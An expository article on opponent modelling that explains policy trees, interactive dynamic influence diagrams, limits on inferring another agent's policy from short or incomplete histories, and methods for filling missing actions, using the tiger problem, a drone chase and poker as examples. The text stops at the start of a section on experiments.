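# Predicting other agents from short or incomplete histories: opponent modelling with sets of candidate models

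## What a model of another agent is

Opponent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting what another agent will do, so that one's own agent can choose better actions. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program, a robot or a person. The word "opponent" comes from chess and similar games, the subject of much of the early work, and researchers still use it when the other agent is a partner.

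Two drones fly over a square field divided into five by five sectors. One is a fugitive heading for a safe house, and the other is chasing it. Both move at the same moment, so the chaser has to choose a direction before it knows which way the fugitive will turn. The fugitive will have left its current position by the time the chaser gets there, so the chaser needs to forecast where it will be next. The chaser is the subject agent, which predicts and then chooses its own actions, and the fugitive is the modelled agent. Often the subject agent has seen the modelled agent act only a handful of times, with parts of the history missing. What can it still predict from that, and should it settle on one forecast or keep several?

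At each step an agent receives an observation, which may be vague or wrong, and takes one action from a fixed list. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything it has observed so far. The history is the subject agent's record, in order, of the modelled agent's observations and actions. This record may be incomplete. For example, a chaser can see where the fugitive flew more easily than it can find out what the fugitive's sensors picked up. A behavioural model is a policy that the subject agent ascribes to the modelled agent.

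*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model more broadly, as a function that takes some part of the recorded interaction as input and outputs a prediction about the modelled agent. The prediction may be the agent's next action, its goal, or a class of behaviour such as "defensive" or "aggressive". If it is a class, the subject agent can use a strategy that it prepared beforehand against that class. In Brown's "fictitious play" (1951), one of the oldest models, each player predicts the other's actions by counting how often the other has made each move and taking those frequencies as the other's strategy.

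An opponent's goal can be the better thing to predict when its destination matters more than its route. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid where fog limited what they could see. A neural network used the learner's recent observations to estimate, for every cell, the probability that the opponent was heading there. To train it, they took finished games and labelled the steps leading up to each time the opponent found food with the cell where it found it. The learner's decision network received the resulting probability map as an extra input layer, alongside the walls and the food.

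The agent with the map never collapsed in training. A plain learner had failed runs in three of the four settings where it learned from one step of reward at a time. The advantage carried over to a food-seeking opponent that the learner had never met. It disappeared against a well-informed opponent that hunted the learner, because that opponent's destination is the learner itself. It also disappeared where food was so plentiful that both kinds of agent did well. Where food was plentiful, blanking out the forecasts after training did not remove the benefit, so part of what looked like good prediction was steadier learning.

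P(a | H) denotes the probability that the modelled agent takes action a after history H. The agent's behaviour is deterministic if, after each history, one action has probability 1. Albrecht and Stone point out that assuming deterministic behaviour makes both learning and planning much easier, but rules out agents that randomise on purpose or make mistakes, as people do. A second assumption concerns whether the agent adapts. The simplest modelled agents react only to their latest observation, while others adapt to earlier events, and some of those build models of their own.

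### The policy tree

The two-agent tiger problem, a standard test problem, shows what a behavioural model looks like written out in full. In the version in Zeng and Doshi's (2014) *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, two agents face two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a pot of gold. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is random again at the next step.

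A policy tree can represent the modelled agent's plan for three steps. The top node is its first action, say "listen". Two branches leave this node, one for a growl from the left and one for a growl from the right, and each leads to a second action. In this example both second actions are also "listen", and two branches leave each of them, which gives four nodes in the bottom row. The agent opens the right door after two growls from the left, opens the left door after two from the right, and listens again after one of each. The tree has seven nodes and a planning horizon (T) of three steps. A path from top to bottom, such as listen, growl left, listen, growl left, open right, is a behaviour sequence. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy tree as a set of such sequences that fit together in this shape.

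The tree is a fixed rule, but it can describe an agent that reacts to events, because the full sequence of observations determines which node comes next.

With k possible observations, such a tree of T steps has 1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−1) = (k^T − 1)/(k − 1) nodes. Each node can hold any available action, so the number of trees is the number of actions raised to the number of nodes. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) calls this growth doubly exponential in the horizon. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) shows all eight two-step trees for two actions and two observations. The modelled agent in the tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 trees at T=3 and 3^15 = 14,348,907 at T=4. A drone with five actions and four observations has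 21 nodes at T=3, and so 5^21 trees, about 4.8 × 10^14.

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour can leave many trees possible. Suppose the modelled agent is deterministic and the subject agent has one complete record of it playing three steps of the tiger problem. The record passes through three of the seven nodes and shows the action at each, which reduces the number of possible trees from 2,187 to 81. At T=4, one complete record still leaves 177,147 trees, and for the drone at T=3 it leaves nearly four trillion. A second record rules out more trees only if it follows a different branch, and the subject agent has little control over this because the branch depends on what the modelled agent observes.

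Sequences of actions and observations are easier to handle than trees because there are far fewer of them. In the tiger problem, the modelled agent has 129 possible sequences of one, two or three actions with the observations between them, and 777 of up to four actions. Aras and colleagues used this to plan with sets of sequences instead of trees, and methods that learn trees from a history also begin by cutting the history into sequences.

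The other reason is that most of the trees are silly. One of the 2,187, for example, always opens the left door straight after a growl from the left. An agent that wants gold and trusts what it hears will use very few of them, and different beliefs often lead to the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi gave a chasing drone thirty models of a fugitive, each with a different initial belief about the fugitive's own position, and the thirty models produced only sixteen distinct behaviours. This reduction depends on knowing what the modelled agent wants and roughly how it reasons. A careless person, or a rival whose rewards are secret, may well be following one of the silly trees.

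### From a prediction to a decision

The subject agent predicts another agent's behaviour so that it can choose a best response, which is the policy that earns it the most against that behaviour. If it knew the other agent's policy for certain, it could treat that policy as part of the environment and find the best response with a single-agent planner, as *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) explains.

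Playing a best response to a model of the other agent differs from two older approaches. Early chess programs planned against a flawless opponent, which is safe but fails to exploit a real opponent's weaknesses. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Zeng and Doshi prefer the best response because a game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium does not specify how to respond when the other agent departs from it.

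In practice, the subject agent has several candidate behaviours for the other agent and is unsure which to expect. The interactive dynamic influence diagram represents this situation in a form that a computer can solve. An ordinary influence diagram is a drawing of one agent's decision problem. Ovals stand for things left to chance, such as the tiger's position or the sound the agent hears. Rectangles stand for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards, and arrows show what depends on what. A dynamic influence diagram repeats the drawing for every time step. The interactive version adds a hexagon, called the model node, which holds the other agent's candidate behaviours.

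If a candidate is itself a decision problem, such as what a fugitive would do if it believed it was just south of the safe house, the computer first solves that problem to get a policy tree. The model node gives each candidate a probability. To predict the chance of an action, the computer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the candidate takes that action, then adds the results. These predictions become the probabilities in an ordinary oval for "what the other agent does". Once these standard parts have replaced the hexagon, a standard method looks ahead through all the subject agent's possible actions and observations to find that agent's own policy tree.

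In the tiger problem, the subject agent's best action can depend on the weights it gives the candidate models. Suppose the model node holds two candidates. The cautious tree, described above, opens no door before the third step. The hasty tree listens once and then opens the door away from the growl. The subject agent has listened twice, heard a growl from the left both times, and is now at the last step. If the modelled agent is cautious, the tiger has not moved, so both growls are evidence of where it is now. The chance that it is on the left is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 97%, and opening the right door earns 6.7 on average. If the modelled agent is hasty, it opened a door at the second step and the tiger was placed again at random, so only the second growl is evidence. The chance is then 85%, and opening the right door loses 6.5 on average, while listening loses 1. The subject agent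 should therefore open the right door if the modelled agent is cautious and listen if it is hasty. If it has only the growls to go on, listening becomes the better choice once its starting weight on the hasty tree passes about 68%.

(The subject agent does have more to go on. It also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, and this is accurate 90% of the time, so a silent second step should shift a good deal of weight to the cautious tree.)

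The first practical limit of this design is the number of candidates. As the game goes on, each candidate may have taken different actions and heard different things, so in the tiger problem the number can grow up to sixfold at every step. Fifty candidates can become 1,800 after two steps. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, Zeng and Doshi's plain method solved a four-step tiger problem in 5.8 seconds but ran out of memory at eight steps. When they merged candidates that predict the same behaviour, which they prove leaves the subject agent's solution unchanged, they solved the eight-step problem in 10.5 seconds. Even with merging, the node can't hold every possible tree, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

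The second limit is that the method needs an action at every node of every candidate. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2024) stress in *Variational Auto-Encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* that a tree with missing actions cannot go into the diagram as it stands, and trees learned from short records have many such gaps.

The same arrangement appears outside this family of diagrams. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a seeker plays against a human-controlled hider. The seeker has a bank of hider policies, each a network trained to imitate recorded play, and keeps a probability for each. Whenever the hider is in view, the seeker plans up to five steps ahead, assuming the hider follows a given policy from the bank.

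### The two test problems in numbers

Most of the experiments on candidate sets in these diagrams use the tiger problem and the drone chase. In the tiger problem, the subject agent has six observations, because each of the two growls can come with any of the three creak signals. The modelled agent has two, because its candidate models leave out the creaks. The rules vary between papers, so rewards from one version are a poor guide to rewards from another. In Pan and colleagues' 2022 version, agents who both open the door to the gold share it. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes a cooperative version in which the two agents have a common reward and hear anything useful only if both of them listen.

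In the drone chase, the chaser tracks the fugitive's position relative to its own. On the five-by-five field, the fugitive can be up to four rows and four columns away in either direction, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 states. The fugitive's problem has 25 states, one for each sector. Both agents can move in four directions or hover and listen, and both have the same four possible readings: the target is to the north, to the south, in the same row, or in the same sector. "In the same row" does not distinguish east from west, so even after a correct reading the chaser may not know which direction the fugitive is in.

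| | Tiger problem | Drone chase |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 81 for the chaser, 25 for the fugitive |
| Actions of each agent | 3 | 5 |
| Observations of the subject agent | 6 | 4 |
| Observations of the modelled agent | 2 | 4 |
| Possible trees for the modelled agent, T=3 | 2,187 | about 4.8 × 10^14 |
| Possible trees for the modelled agent, T=4 | 14,348,907 | about 2.6 × 10^59 |

Zeng and Doshi add noise to the chaser's observations and moves. The chaser gets the right reading with probability 0.8 when it hovers and a random reading when it moves. A move takes it to the intended position with probability 0.67 and otherwise to a neighbouring one. Capture gives a reward of 50, and every other action gives −5. The fugitive knows where the safe house is but not where it is itself, can sense the house only from an adjacent sector, and ignores the chaser.

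In simulations, a chaser had thirty candidate models of the fugitive in its model node and placed itself roughly between the fugitive and the safe house. It caught the fugitive in 65% of runs, lost it in 25%, and did neither in the rest. These figures are rough because each planning method had only twenty runs. The test also favoured the chaser, because Zeng and Doshi drew the fugitive's actual behaviour from the same thirty candidates.

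## What a short history shows and what it leaves out

Zeng and Doshi gave their chaser thirty candidate models, one of which was the fugitive's real behaviour. A subject agent that has only a history must infer the policy behind the modelled agent's actions, and usually many policies fit. In the tiger problem, one complete record of three steps still leaves 81 possible policy trees. A longer record reduces some of this uncertainty, but some remains however long the subject agent watches.

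### Policies that no record can separate

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a small poker game with uncertainty that a longer history does not remove. The modelled agent gets a king or a jack with equal probability, then makes a big bet of $10 or a small bet of $1. The subject agent always holds a queen, which beats the jack and loses to the king. It can call (match the bet) or fold (give up the hand). To keep the analysis simple, the subject agent never sees the modelled agent's card and does not learn its winnings until all the hands are over.

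Suppose half the modelled agent's bets are big. It may be betting big with every king and small with every jack, bluffing by betting big with every jack and small with every king, or betting big half the time with either card. If b_K and b_J are its probabilities of betting big with each card, the subject agent can estimate only their average from the bets, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits equally well. A thousand more hands would make that estimate more precise but would not help tell these pairs apart. The difference matters because the subject agent should fold to a big bet from a player who bets big with kings, but call if the player is bluffing with jacks.

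*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof about such cases. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that works only from the records will choose the same action in both, or choose with the same probabilities if it randomises. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. More records of the same kind do not change this, but an experiment can, such as paying to see a card in the poker game.

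Some ambiguity of this kind does no harm. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) call two strategies of the modelled agent observationally equivalent if, whatever the subject agent does, both give it the same probability of each possible observation. If the subject agent sees its own winnings after every play, as they assume, any policy it uses earns the same on average against two equivalent strategies, so a best response to one is a best response to the other. In the king-or-jack game, the subject agent doesn't see what it won after calling. If it did, it would also know the card, and the bluffer and the honest bettor would no longer be equivalent. It would still have to call sometimes to tell them apart, because a player who folds every hand gets identical records from both.

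In other cases, the policies differ but rarely lead to different play. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing programs from their behaviour, quite different programs can act almost identically over a limited number of trials. A reconstruction may therefore be only one of many programs that fit the observed behaviour, and it may match the original in all the usual situations but go wrong in a rare one that matters a great deal.

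### Where the gaps come from

The most obvious thing a short history leaves out is how the other agent would act in situations that never came up. Which situations come up depends partly on the modelling agent's own choices. If a poker player bets and the opponent folds, the hand gives no evidence of what the opponent would have done after a check, as Ganzfried notes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025).

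Even perfect knowledge of old situations may not be enough to predict behaviour in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that prescribes one of two treatments. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can see. The system has correctly learned that treatment A works for two patients in five and treatment B for three in five, and how those results are correlated with blood pressure. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Two accounts of how the treatments work match every past result exactly. On one account, B now works for four patients in five and A for one. On the other, A works for four in five and B for two. An observer who has watched every past prescription still can't predict the next one, because the system could have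 learned either account.

The past data restrict the system's estimate of B's success rate minus A's to between −0.4 and +0.8, when it could otherwise have been anywhere from −1 to 1. In other examples the range is narrow enough to rule out a choice, and this is more likely if the new conditions were already common in that data.

Sometimes the modelled agent acts but the subject agent misses it. In the tiger problem, the only clue to the other agent's move is an unreliable creak. In the drone chase, a hovering chaser that gets the reading "same row" twice cannot tell whether the fugitive stayed put or moved east. Methods that learn policy trees mostly avoid this difficulty by starting from a clean log of the modelled agent's own actions and observations, but a chaser has no such log during the chase. *Toward data-driven solutions to interactive dynamic influence diagrams* (Pan, Tang and colleagues,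 2021) takes its logs from simulated drone chases and from replays of the strategy game StarCraft.

A history may also show the modelled agent's actions but not the information behind them. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) distinguish games that reveal the other players' private information fully, partly or not at all. Poker is the standard example of a game that reveals it partly.

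The last source of gaps is a change of policy by the modelled agent, which can leave the subject agent with a long history but no evidence about the current policy. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick warn that an estimate based on all past plays may then predict the next one poorly. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, raise the same worry and look for responses that exploit the data without losing much if the data are misleading. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, assume a fixed opponent, though they admit this is unrealistic, and mention that some poker programs give older hands less weight.

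It can be impossible to tell from the record of a single episode (one complete run of the game) whether an agent adapted during it. *MMLA* (2026), a paper about learning systems that keep a memory, proves that for any agent that adapts during an episode, there is a fixed policy that takes each action after each history exactly as often as the adapting agent would on average. A player who loses patience and starts bluffing after two lost hands looks the same as one whose unchanging rule is "bluff after two losses". A policy tree can therefore represent an agent that adapts, provided that the tree is long enough, the record starts where the agent started, and no mood carries over from one episode to the next.

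### The folded hand

Ganzfried works out the hidden-information case in Kuhn poker, which is played with a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players puts in a dollar and gets one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet another dollar. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet. Whoever faces a bet must call or fold. The players see each other's cards only if neither folds. Hidden cards are also common in bigger games. In a University of Groningen study, a player's cards stayed hidden in over 90% of the Texas hold 'em games.

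Ganzfried describes what each player can see with an "observability function". For every way a hand can end, it lists all the endings that look the same to that player. If the first player bets with a king and the second calls with a queen, the list has one entry. If the second player folds the queen, it has two, "folded a queen" and "folded a jack". The deal makes the two cards equally likely, so under a candidate strategy that folds queens with probability f_Q and jacks with probability f_J, the chance of seeing a fold is

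½ f_Q + ½ f_J.

Southey and colleagues treat full-size poker the same way, adding up over every hand the folder could have held.

Summing over the cards the other player might have held lets the subject agent learn from hands in which it never saw that player's card. Suppose the subject agent bets with a king 200 times, and the other player gets the queen 100 times and the jack 100 times. The other player calls with 60 of the queens and 20 of the jacks, so the subject agent sees 80 cards and 120 folds. Because the queen and jack are equally likely, it expects about 100 queens. It saw 60, so about 40 of the folds were queens. If it used only the 80 hands in which it saw both cards, it would conclude that this player never folds, because all of those hands ended in a call.

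Such reasoning works only if the observations are informative enough. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if its model approaches the true strategy, assuming that strategy stays fixed, as the number of hands grows without limit. The proof of consistency requires the subject agent to have a set of its own strategies under which no two strategies of the other player would look alike, and to keep using each of them for a share of the hands that doesn't shrink to zero. Ganzfried writes that "merely visiting every opponent information set is insufficient", where an information set is a situation as the player in it sees it. In the king-or-jack game, for example, the modelled agent faces both of its situations all the time, but its bets still don't separate the strategies. Playing a best response to the current model doesn't guarantee enough information either. A player convinced that a bet always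 means a king will fold to every bet, and so never see the jack that would correct the mistake.

In the experiment, Ganzfried's method searched for the single most probable strategy given all the hands, starting from a mild assumption that every action is equally likely. It played 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents and ended with average winnings of $0.573 a hand, compared with $0.576 for a player who knew the opponent's strategy exactly. Three older methods, which considered only ten candidate strategies drawn at random beforehand, ended between $0.537 and $0.557. The test was easy because the opponents came from the same distribution that the method assumed, and a player in Kuhn poker has only six situations to act in.

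The older methods fell short because of their candidate models, and no amount of data would have helped. In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and no candidate plays it more than half the time, so no weighting of the candidates can match the opponent. Even if the opponent's strategy is the exact average of the candidates, the weights normally concentrate on the single candidate that fits best.

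Larger games need far longer records. Nguyen and colleagues tested their methods in a bargaining game and in Leduc poker, a small research version of hold 'em with 468 situations per player. They measured how much the subject agent loses by responding to its model instead of the opponent's true strategy, as a percentage of the loss from assuming completely random play. Methods with no candidate strategies needed ten or a hundred observed plays per situation to bring this below 7%, which in Leduc means 4,680 or 46,800 hands. Southey and colleagues estimate that a match against a person may last no more than two or three hundred hands. With a suitable library of candidate strategies, a tenth of a play per situation was enough, or about 47 hands in Leduc. The library did no better than assuming random play, however long the record, against opponents that no mixture of its strategies could reproduce.

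### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify gaps in data by their cause, following Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*. The cause determines whether the remaining data are still a fair sample.

Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap does not depend on the modelled agent or its situation. For example, a faulty recorder might drop one in ten steps of a drone chase, whatever the drones are doing. The remaining steps are a smaller but still representative sample.

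Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things that are on record. Suppose the log records the weather at every step but loses half of the fugitive's moves in fog and none in clear air. Of 200 steps, 100 are foggy. The fugitive hovers in 60% of the foggy steps and 20% of the clear ones, or 40% overall. In the 150 steps with a recorded move, it hovers 50 times, or 33%, which is too low. But if the subject agent estimates the rates in fog and clear air separately, it still gets 60% and 20%.

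Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for all the recorded data. For example, suppose a ridge north of the fugitive hides most moves in that direction. Of 100 moves from this spot, 40 go north, and the chaser records only 10 of those along with all the other 60. Moves north then make up 14% of the record, although they were 40% of the actual moves. Sorting the steps by weather won't correct this estimate, because the chaser has to know about the ridge.

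The folded hand looks like a clear case of "not at random", because players tend to fold weak cards and those are the cards that stay hidden. By Rubin's definition, though, it counts as missing at random. A card stays hidden because somebody folded, and the fold is on record. This is why adding up over the possible cards gives the right answer without any separate account of how cards come to be hidden. Throwing the folded hands away still gives a badly wrong answer. In the fog example the recorded cause of the gaps is part of the situation, so the subject agent can sort by it and lose nothing. In poker the recorded cause is the very action that the subject agent wants to predict. (In live poker, a player who loses at the showdown may be allowed to throw the cards away unseen. Those cards are missing not at random, since a card stays hidden because it was the losing one.)

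### From one long record to policy trees

When the log of the modelled agent's actions and observations is clean, every gap in a policy tree corresponds to a situation that never came up. Pan and colleagues' 2024 method for building these trees shows how quickly gaps appear. It starts from a single record of L steps and a planning horizon T much shorter than L, and applies four operators.

*Split* cuts the L-step record into consecutive pieces of T steps. Each piece is one path through a possible tree, and its probability is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of pieces, L/T.

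*Union* sorts the paths by their first action and then by the sequence of observations that followed. With k possible observations, k^(T−1) such sequences can follow each first action.

*Roulette* picks a first action at random, in proportion to how often it occurs. For each sequence of observations after that action, it picks one of the recorded paths in the same way. Repeating this gives as many trees as the user wants, and the trees can differ.

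*Graphing* joins the chosen paths into a tree, removing duplicate links so that paths with the same beginning share it.

Take the cautious agent in the tiger problem, which opens a door only after two growls from the same side. Suppose it really does start this plan afresh every three steps. A record of 18 steps splits into six pieces:

| Piece | First action | Growl | Second action | Growl | Third action |
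|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | listen | left | listen | left | open right |
| 2 | listen | left | listen | right | listen |
| 3 | listen | left | listen | left | open right |
| 4 | listen | right | listen | left | listen |
| 5 | listen | left | listen | left | open right |
| 6 | listen | left | listen | right | listen |

Every piece begins with "listen", so union puts them all in one group, with four possible sequences of growls. Three pieces have the sequence left-left, which gives it a probability of 1/2. Two have left-right (1/3), one has right-left (1/6), and none has right-right. Graphing gives a tree with six of its seven nodes filled in. The empty node is the action after two growls from the right. Pieces with the same growls are identical, so running roulette a hundred times gives a hundred copies of this tree.

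A person would immediately guess that the agent opens the left door there. That guess relies on knowing that the two doors are alike. The 18 steps contain no evidence of that, and three trees fit them equally well.

Roulette can also produce a tree with two different actions on the same branch. It picks a path for each sequence of growls separately, so two paths that share a first growl may have different second actions. Graphing removes only identical links, so it keeps both actions. Pan and colleagues' 2021 procedure avoids this by starting a new tree whenever a path conflicts with the existing ones.

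### Does each piece start the plan afresh?

The split operator treats the first action of every piece as the root of a tree. Pan and colleagues (2024) justify this by saying that an agent often cannot store many trees, so it has to run through its policy from the root repeatedly. If the agent does this and its cycle is as long as each piece, the cuts match the points where it returns to the root. But other agents carry their beliefs from one piece into the next.

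An agent might keep a running tally of growls, listening until one side leads by two, then opening the opposite door and starting again from zero. For simplicity, this example assumes that the other agent never opens a door. If a long record of this agent is cut into three-step pieces, about 36% of them begin with the tally at zero, 36% with one side ahead by one, and 27% with the agent about to open a door. Of the pieces that begin with listening and a growl from the left, 37% continue with the agent opening the right door, which it never does after one growl when starting from zero. So the subject agent would mistake a patient agent with a single rule for a mixture of the cautious and hasty agents.

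Whether this matters depends on how the two agents meet. If the subject agent joins at an arbitrary moment, the pieces are a fair sample of the next three steps it might see. If both agents start together from scratch, 37% is far too high. Recording separate encounters avoids this problem. In the 2021 StarCraft data, each battle ran until one or both of the opposing units died, so each record had a real beginning. In the tiger problem, it would also be natural to cut the history whenever a door is opened, since the tiger's position is then random again, but the pieces would have different lengths.

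### Throwing incomplete trees away

An influence diagram needs complete trees, and the simplest way to get them is to discard the incomplete ones. In the example above, this would leave no candidates, although the record had narrowed 2,187 trees down to three.

Suppose the modelled agent has two possible observations, equally likely at each step, and the record contains ten passes through the tree, all with the same first action. At T=3 there are four paths. The probability that all four appear is

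1 − 4(3/4)¹⁰ + 6(1/2)¹⁰ − 4(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The second term subtracts the cases in which a particular path is missing, and the later terms correct for counting some cases more than once. The tree is probably complete at T=3, but at T=4 there are eight paths, and the same calculation gives about a 3% chance that none is missing.

The average number of passes needed to see all n paths is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The table gives this average for the two test problems, assuming the observations are equally likely and every pass has the same first action.

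| Possible observations | Planning horizon | Paths | Average passes to see them all | Steps of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tiger problem) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 (tiger problem) | 4 | 8 | 22 | 87 |
| 4 (drone chase) | 3 | 16 | 54 | 162 |
| 4 (drone chase) | 4 | 64 | 304 | 1,214 |

In practice, observation sequences are rarely equally likely. An agent that listens twice in the tiger problem usually hears the same side both times, so left-right and right-left each occur in only about 13% of passes. That lowers the chance of a complete tree after ten passes from 78% to 53%.

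The hasty agent's complete tree is recovered more often. After the agent opens a door at the second step, the next growl is equally likely to come from either side, so its four paths are equally common and ten passes reveal the whole tree 78% of the time. Suppose there are a hundred cautious agents and a hundred hasty ones, with ten passes on record for each. Discarding incomplete trees leaves about 53 from the cautious agents and 78 from the hasty ones, so the subject agent would conclude that 60% of agents are hasty, when the true figure is half. This bias arises without any recording failure or concealment, because the agents' own actions affect how varied their observations are, and so which trees are complete.

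Discarding incomplete trees is more likely to remove rare behaviour than common behaviour. Suppose a record of 33 pieces has 30 that begin with listening and three that begin with opening a door. Three pieces cannot cover four paths, so every tree that begins with opening a door is incomplete. Once these trees are discarded, the candidate set contains no agent that opens a door straight away, though the subject agent saw this happen three times.

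Discarding incomplete trees is harmless in two cases. In the first, the record is long enough to complete nearly every tree, including those for rare first actions, so there is hardly anything to discard. Pan and colleagues likewise consider discarding feasible only with abundant data, and say that most records are too short. In the second, the gaps have nothing to do with behaviour, as when a disk failure destroys files, and the surviving trees still include all the behaviours that matter. If the only gaps are in situations that cannot arise during the coming encounter, the trees are still worth keeping, and any action can fill the gaps. In every other case it is better to use the incomplete trees, either by estimating their missing actions or by training a neural network on them to generate complete ones.

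## Filling in missing actions

After 18 steps of the cautious agent's play in the tiger problem, one node of its policy tree was still empty, the action to take after two growls from the right. Imputation fills that node with an estimate so that the complete tree can go into the subject agent's influence diagram. The true action is to open the left door, so this tree is useful for checking the four methods researchers have tried.

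### Drawing an action

The simplest method fills each empty node with an action drawn uniformly from the full list. It completes the cautious tree correctly one time in three. Another third of the time, it produces an agent that opens the right-hand door after hearing the tiger behind it twice. With more gaps, success is much less likely. A drone's three-step tree has 21 nodes, and if five are empty, random drawing fills all five correctly once in 5^5 = 3,125 attempts. Gaps also come in blocks, because a record that lacks an early observation also lacks everything that would have followed it. In a four-step tiger tree, if one of the two possible growls was never heard after the first action, seven of the fifteen nodes are empty.

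A better-informed method draws the action from observed frequencies. Pan and colleagues outline it in their 2024 paper, and it works roughly like this:

1. For each pair of a previous action and a latest observation, count how often each next action followed in the record.
2. Divide by the total for that pair to get probabilities.
3. At each empty node, look up the pair that leads to it and draw an action with those probabilities.

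The empty node in the cautious tree comes after "listen" and a growl from the right. That pair occurs three times in the record, and the agent listened again each time, so the method fills the node with "listen" on every draw. This is always wrong because in all three cases the growl was the first the agent had heard from the right, and this agent acts only on the second.

In *Learning Behaviors in Agents Systems with Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2015), Conroy, Zeng and colleagues were the first to use behaviour learned from data in these diagrams. Previously, modellers had to write the other agent's model by hand, which is hard when that agent is a human player. Conroy, Zeng and colleagues learned from replays of real-time strategy games, aiming for a full profile of the player's behaviour, and tested the method on two cases.

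### Borrowing from complete trees

The other two methods come from Pan and colleagues' 2021 paper. Both assume that agents with similar beliefs behave alike, so an incomplete tree is probably a partial view of some behaviour that appears in full elsewhere in the data.

Clustering lets a similar complete tree stand in for the incomplete one:

1. Take every complete tree as the centre of a cluster. If there are none, take the trees with the fewest gaps.
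2. Put each remaining tree in the cluster whose centre differs from it at the fewest nodes.
3. In each cluster, choose as the new centre the tree whose differences from the others add up to the least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop changing, then use only the centres as candidates.

The stand-in replaces the whole tree, including the parts that the subject agent observed. In the record of 33 pieces, for example, the trees that begin with opening a door are incomplete. They would join a cluster whose central tree begins with listening, so the behaviour of opening a door first would be lost, just as it is when incomplete trees are discarded.

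The distance in step 2 also ignores where the trees differ. Changing a tree's first action or its action after "left, right" gives a distance of 1 in both cases, although the first action matters in every encounter and the later one in about 13% of them. Pan and colleagues attribute the method's unstable results to this. The distance also often can't determine which complete tree to choose. If an empty node counts as no difference, the three complete trees that fit the cautious agent's record are all at distance 0 from its incomplete tree, so the choice depends on which of them is in the data.

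The behavioural compatibility test copies only the missing branch, and only from a tree that behaves alike around the gap:

1. Find the step at which the incomplete tree first lacks a branch, and note the action at the node just above the gap.
2. Look in a complete tree for a node at the same step with the same action. If there isn't one, reject that tree.
3. For each observation, work out what share of the passes through the node continued with that observation and the action that followed it. Do this for both trees and add up the differences.
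4. If the total is below a threshold ε, move one step down and compare again, as far as the trees go.
5. Copy the missing branch from the node that passes. If several pass, use the one with the smallest difference.

Pan and colleagues adapted the test from methods for learning probabilistic automata, which are machines that move between a few states at random. They expected it to work because players in strategy games approach an enemy in many ways but tend to attack in the same way once they are within range.

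Their published example uses the tiger problem. In the incomplete tree, the agent listens, hears a growl from the left and listens again in 4 of 10 cases, and there is no branch for a growl from the right. A complete tree has two places with the same actions, where the shares are 5 of 12 and 8 of 18. The comparison is

|4/10 − 5/12| = 0.017 < |4/10 − 8/18| = 0.044,

so the algorithm copies the branch from the first place: after a growl from the right, the agent opens the left door.

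This result is sensible, but the margin is mostly noise with counts this small. One more case of the same kind would have turned 4/10 into 5/11. The differences would then be 0.038 and 0.010, and the algorithm would have copied from the second place. Also, if an agent always does the same thing after a given growl, the share depends on how often that growl came, and therefore on where the tiger was. Similar shares suggest that the two agents were in similar situations, but they are weaker evidence that the two would do the same thing next.

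Neither method can fill the gap from the 18-step record alone, because it contains no complete tree. Clustering would make the incomplete tree its own centre, and the compatibility test would have no complete tree to copy from. Suppose the subject agent also has a complete tree from a hasty agent. Clustering makes that tree the only centre, so it models the cautious agent as hasty. The compatibility test rejects the hasty tree, which has no "listen" at the second step. That is the better outcome, although the published algorithm has no step for a tree that has no match. If the extra tree came from another cautious agent, both methods would give the right answer.

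### Drones and StarCraft

Pan and colleagues compared three ways of completing trees: random actions, clustering and the compatibility test. They also included a planner that did no learning because it already had hand-built candidates for the fugitive's decision model.

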